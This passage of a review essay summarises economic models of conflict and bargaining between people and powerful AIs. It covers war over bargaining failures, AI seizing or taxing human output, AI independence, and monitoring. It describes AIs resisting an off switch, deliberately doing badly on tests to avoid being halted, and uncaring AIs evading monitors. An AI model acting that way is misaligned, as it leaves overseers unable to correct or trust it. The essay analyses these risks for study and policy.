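Writing alone, Goldstein is less hopeful. In the bargaining model of war, two sides that agree on each side's odds of winning and trust each other's promises can find a deal that both prefer to fighting. He argues that people and AIs would find both conditions unusually hard to meet.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything. If each side puts its own chance of winning above 0.625, each expects more than half of the original total from fighting (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are more likely with AI than between states. Nobody can convert a score on an AI test into the odds of winning a war. People and AIs have no earlier wars to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, would not work against software. Developers do not write an AI's plans and cannot easily read them. The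 two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who assume that AIs will always obey may put their own chance of winning at 1 and see no reason to negotiate.

Even if people and an AI agreed on the odds, people would have reason to doubt that the AI would keep its promises once it grew stronger. Goldstein expects AI's power to grow quickly and sometimes suddenly. More data and computing power improve AI fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared abruptly, and AI can help to build better AI. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, as in Powell's account.

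Some of the bargains that people would most want would shift the balance of power between them and the AI. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and being allowed to improve itself even a little would strengthen it. A compromise on either issue would still shift power.

Goldstein also fears that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river or avoid using gas, because each side can recognise the limit and expects the other to respect it. He takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, and adds that many such limits work because the two sides are alike. An army has a reason to spare enemy civilians if it wants the enemy to spare its own. An AI may have no civilians to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

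His proposals include better tests of AI abilities, a cap on how fast AI improves, and property and contract rights. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, possibly in Antarctica, so that a war might stay within its borders.

Goldstein considers only AIs of roughly human power. If an AI were far stronger, both sides would probably agree on who would win, which would remove one of his main causes of war. They could then settle quickly, but largely on the AI's terms. His argument about shifts in power applies mainly to the years before the AI became far stronger, when people could still stop it from gaining power.

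### Sanctions and rival AIs

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models a far stronger AI. The AI is indifferent to people and aims to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson first assumes that people can defend themselves, then removes their protections one by one.

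A government that can still punish the AI will deter theft only if punishment would do people less harm than the theft. Suppose people lose 8 from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing the AI. They would punish it, so the AI pays for its zinc. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they would put up with the theft, so the AI steals. People might therefore tolerate some minor theft even by an AI they could control.

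Suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If people can move their zinc production to a rival's territory, an AI that takes everything this year will find much less to take next year. A patient AI will therefore take only part of what they produce. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The competition protects people only as long as they can leave and the AIs don't collude. Bengal's weavers, for example, had several buyers until the English East India Company drove the others away.

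### When taxing pays better than seizing

Thompson argues that even if people have nowhere to go, a single dominant AI has a reason to leave them something. If it takes everything this year, it gets *S*, but people then have less reason to produce, so it collects only *s* in each later year. Alternatively, it can take a tax of *T* every year and leave people enough to make working worthwhile. Thompson borrows this logic from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure autocrat may rob his subjects less than a passing bandit would.

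Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives to next year's income compared with this year's. Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when *T* ≥ *S*(1 − δ) + δ*s*, which rearranges to:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The AI weighs the extra *S* − *T* it would gain this year against the *T* − *s* it would lose every year after. Thompson gives no figures, but suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 5. Seizing everything then brings 60 more than taxing this year and 35 less in each later year. The condition becomes 95δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.63. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 145.

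Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, since people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. Other researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term goals to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that such goals would give an AI more reason to take everything at once. Even an AI that could last indefinitely may care little about taxes it would collect in ten years if it expects its developer to replace it within a year.

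Avoiding total seizure is also a low standard. The model does not determine the size of the tax, and Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. He thinks a patient AI would feed, heal and educate its slaves if this raised their output. Banda's planters, who could buy more slaves, did not take such care of the ones they had.

The result depends on Thompson's assumption that *s* is smaller than *T*, so that ruining people always reduces the AI's future income. The following example, which is not in his paper, drops that assumption. If the AI used what it seized to build machines that do the producers' work, and then collected 50 a year instead of 5, the condition would become 50δ ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 1.2, which no δ below 1 satisfies. The Dutch company did something similar in Banda, using enslaved workers instead of machines.

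In this version, a more patient AI is worse for people. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of seizing from 550 to 5,050 and the value of taxing from 400 to 4,000. The AI would keep taxing only if the machines cost more than the difference between the two, which is 150 when δ is 0.9 and 1,050 when δ is 0.99.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people and no future income to protect. He adapts Leeson's account of African villagers who kept little worth stealing and traded on credit. In his version, people make only enough zinc for themselves, so the AI must either pay in advance for more or ignore them. If buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 7, the AI will buy as long as it values later gains at least 0.7 times as much as immediate ones.

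Credit protects people only if the AI cannot force them to make zinc and cannot mine it without them. It could not have protected villagers in the Congo Free State, where armed agents stayed. People also cannot protect their land this way, because the land is there whether or not they produce anything.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires people to be unable to punish the AI or leave, and the AI to be impatient. But impatience isn't necessary if the AI can easily replace them. He also briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect of its work, and that they could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since by assumption they have nothing it needs.

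### Independence and the human share

The model in Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) centres on the AI's need for people. People get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest.

The AI works at full productivity only if people get at least a share x̄ of resources, which sustains the human labour and institutions it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of that level. This fraction measures the AI's independence and ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing without people, to 1, if it loses no productivity without them. A second threshold, *x*<sub>h</sub>, is the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. It is less than 1 because AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. If it makes them five times as productive, *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.2.

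Suppose at first that the AI does not care about people at all. If it takes everything, it produces θ times its maximum. If it leaves people a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − *x* times its maximum. It therefore gives up at most 1 − θ. People need more than *x*<sub>h</sub> to come out ahead, so exchange can leave both sides better off only if:

θ < 1 − max(x̄, *x*<sub>h</sub>)

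With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.2 and x̄ at 0.1, both sides can gain only if θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.7, the AI will give up as much as 0.3, and any share between 0.2 and 0.3 benefits both. At θ = 0.85, it will still give people 0.1 to keep them working, because getting 0.9 with their help is better than getting 0.85 without it. But it will not give them more than 0.15, so they are worse off than before AI even though they are still trading. At θ = 0.95, it gives them nothing.

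The AI's capability does not appear in the condition, because an AI a thousand times more productive would gain a thousand times more both from cooperating and from taking everything. In this model, greater independence therefore ends exchange, but greater strength alone does not.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but people may still get a bad one. An AI with all the bargaining power will pay them only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's quantities. The condition held in 62 per cent of them, but exchange left both sides better off in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose and are not forecasts.

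If several human groups can supply what the AI needs, competition between them drives the price down until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do well long after everyone else had lost their leverage, and the rest would then depend on how that group treated them.

### Costs, promises and care

People can also have leverage through their ability to do damage. Mohseni measures this as γ, the share of its maximum output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed. People can stay above their old standard of living only if *x*<sub>h</sub> is less than 1 − θ + γ. If *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.2 and θ is 0.95, dependence (1 − θ) contributes only 0.05, so γ must exceed 0.15.

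If the damage people can do stays the same while the AI's output grows tenfold, γ also falls tenfold, for example from 0.3 to 0.03. A system that destroyed a fixed share of the AI's chips, like the one Salib and Goldstein suggest, would keep its value better than one that did a fixed amount of damage. However, Mohseni would not call the resulting peace mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

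Mohseni adds a stage at which people can still halt the development of more independent AI. They halt it if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now, even if another division would leave both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would solve this, but the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. He therefore wants people to build such commitments while they can still stop the AI.

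In one of his examples, an AI that cares somewhat about people leads to more wasteful halts than one that doesn't care at all. People get a better deal from the caring AI now, so they have more to lose later. The problem disappears only when the AI's care is nearly perfect. A rule of halting any AI that seems too capable also gives capable AIs a reason to do badly on tests, even an AI that means well but wants its work to continue.

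Once the AI is fully independent and people can no longer hurt it, it leaves them as well off as before only if it cares enough about them. Mohseni gives their welfare a weight α in the AI's decisions and the AI's own goal a weight of 1 − α. The minimum α is κ*x*<sub>h</sub>/(κ*x*<sub>h</sub> + *b*), where κ is how much the AI can produce from one unit of resources and *b* is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 for a κ of 10, 0.97 for 100 and 0.997 for 1,000.

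These numbers depend on the units, but the reason they rise does not: the more an AI can do with a piece of land, the more it gives up by leaving the land to people. This assumes that the AI's goals are never satisfied, so that extra resources become more valuable to it as it grows more capable. If its goals have a limit, there is also a limit to how much it must care about people to leave them the land, and moderate care may be enough.

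Caring AIs also have to survive competition from uncaring ones. Suppose that caring AIs leave people a fifth of their resources, that uncaring ones leave nothing, and that AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30 per cent of what those AIs have, uncaring AIs keep 85 per cent on average while caring ones keep 80 per cent, so the uncaring AIs spread. This is an argument for strict monitoring, and for not relying on monitors drawn from the AIs they watch.

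### Three objections

An AI that didn't care about people at all would lose something with every unit of resources it left to them, however small their share. Mohseni accepts that economic growth could make that share so small that an AI would hardly notice it, and that the AI would then need less concern for people to leave it to them. But people would still need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

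An independent AI might also leave people alone. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without using anything people have. People would then keep what they had before, but the two sides would no longer help each other. He expects an AI with insatiable goals to want the same land, energy and materials that people use, and it would not need a war to get them if it could outbid people. The assumption of insatiable goals is the weakest point in the case for pessimism, since nobody knows whether a future AI would have them.

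Mohseni replies to people who trust in law that someone has to enforce it. Rights to trade restrain an AI only while it gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. If people can no longer enforce the law, either another AI must do so, in which case that AI's goals matter, or the AI must have a restraint built in, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the people who don't control it depend on the goodwill of those who do.

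### Whether AI will go on needing people

Thompson and Mohseni agree that an AI that needs people's output will keep people working, however strong it is, but they judge the result differently. If the AI taxed away most of what people made, that would not be a catastrophe in Thompson's sense, but it could easily leave people worse off than before AI, which Mohseni counts as failure.

Their more important disagreement is about how long AIs will need people. Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, since a superintelligent AI would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something. If they account for a tenth of what the AI produces but need a fifth of the resources to live as well as before, their work does not make up for the resources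 they use. Competition between AIs can raise the human share only to 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent. Thompson's market for theft would then disappear too, since an AI has no reason to compete for producers it doesn't need. But Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. They might not if new tasks for people keep appearing.

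AI in late 2026 still depends heavily on people. According to Mohseni, this dependence would end with AI that can do all the work people do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. AI has got further with software than with physical work. Thompson notes that by 2025 OpenAI's staff were handing repetitive, well-defined coding tasks to an AI agent. People still build and run the chip factories, power stations and data centres. Salib and Goldstein judge that people are far better than AI at most work that involves handling complicated objects, but don't expect this advantage to last very long.
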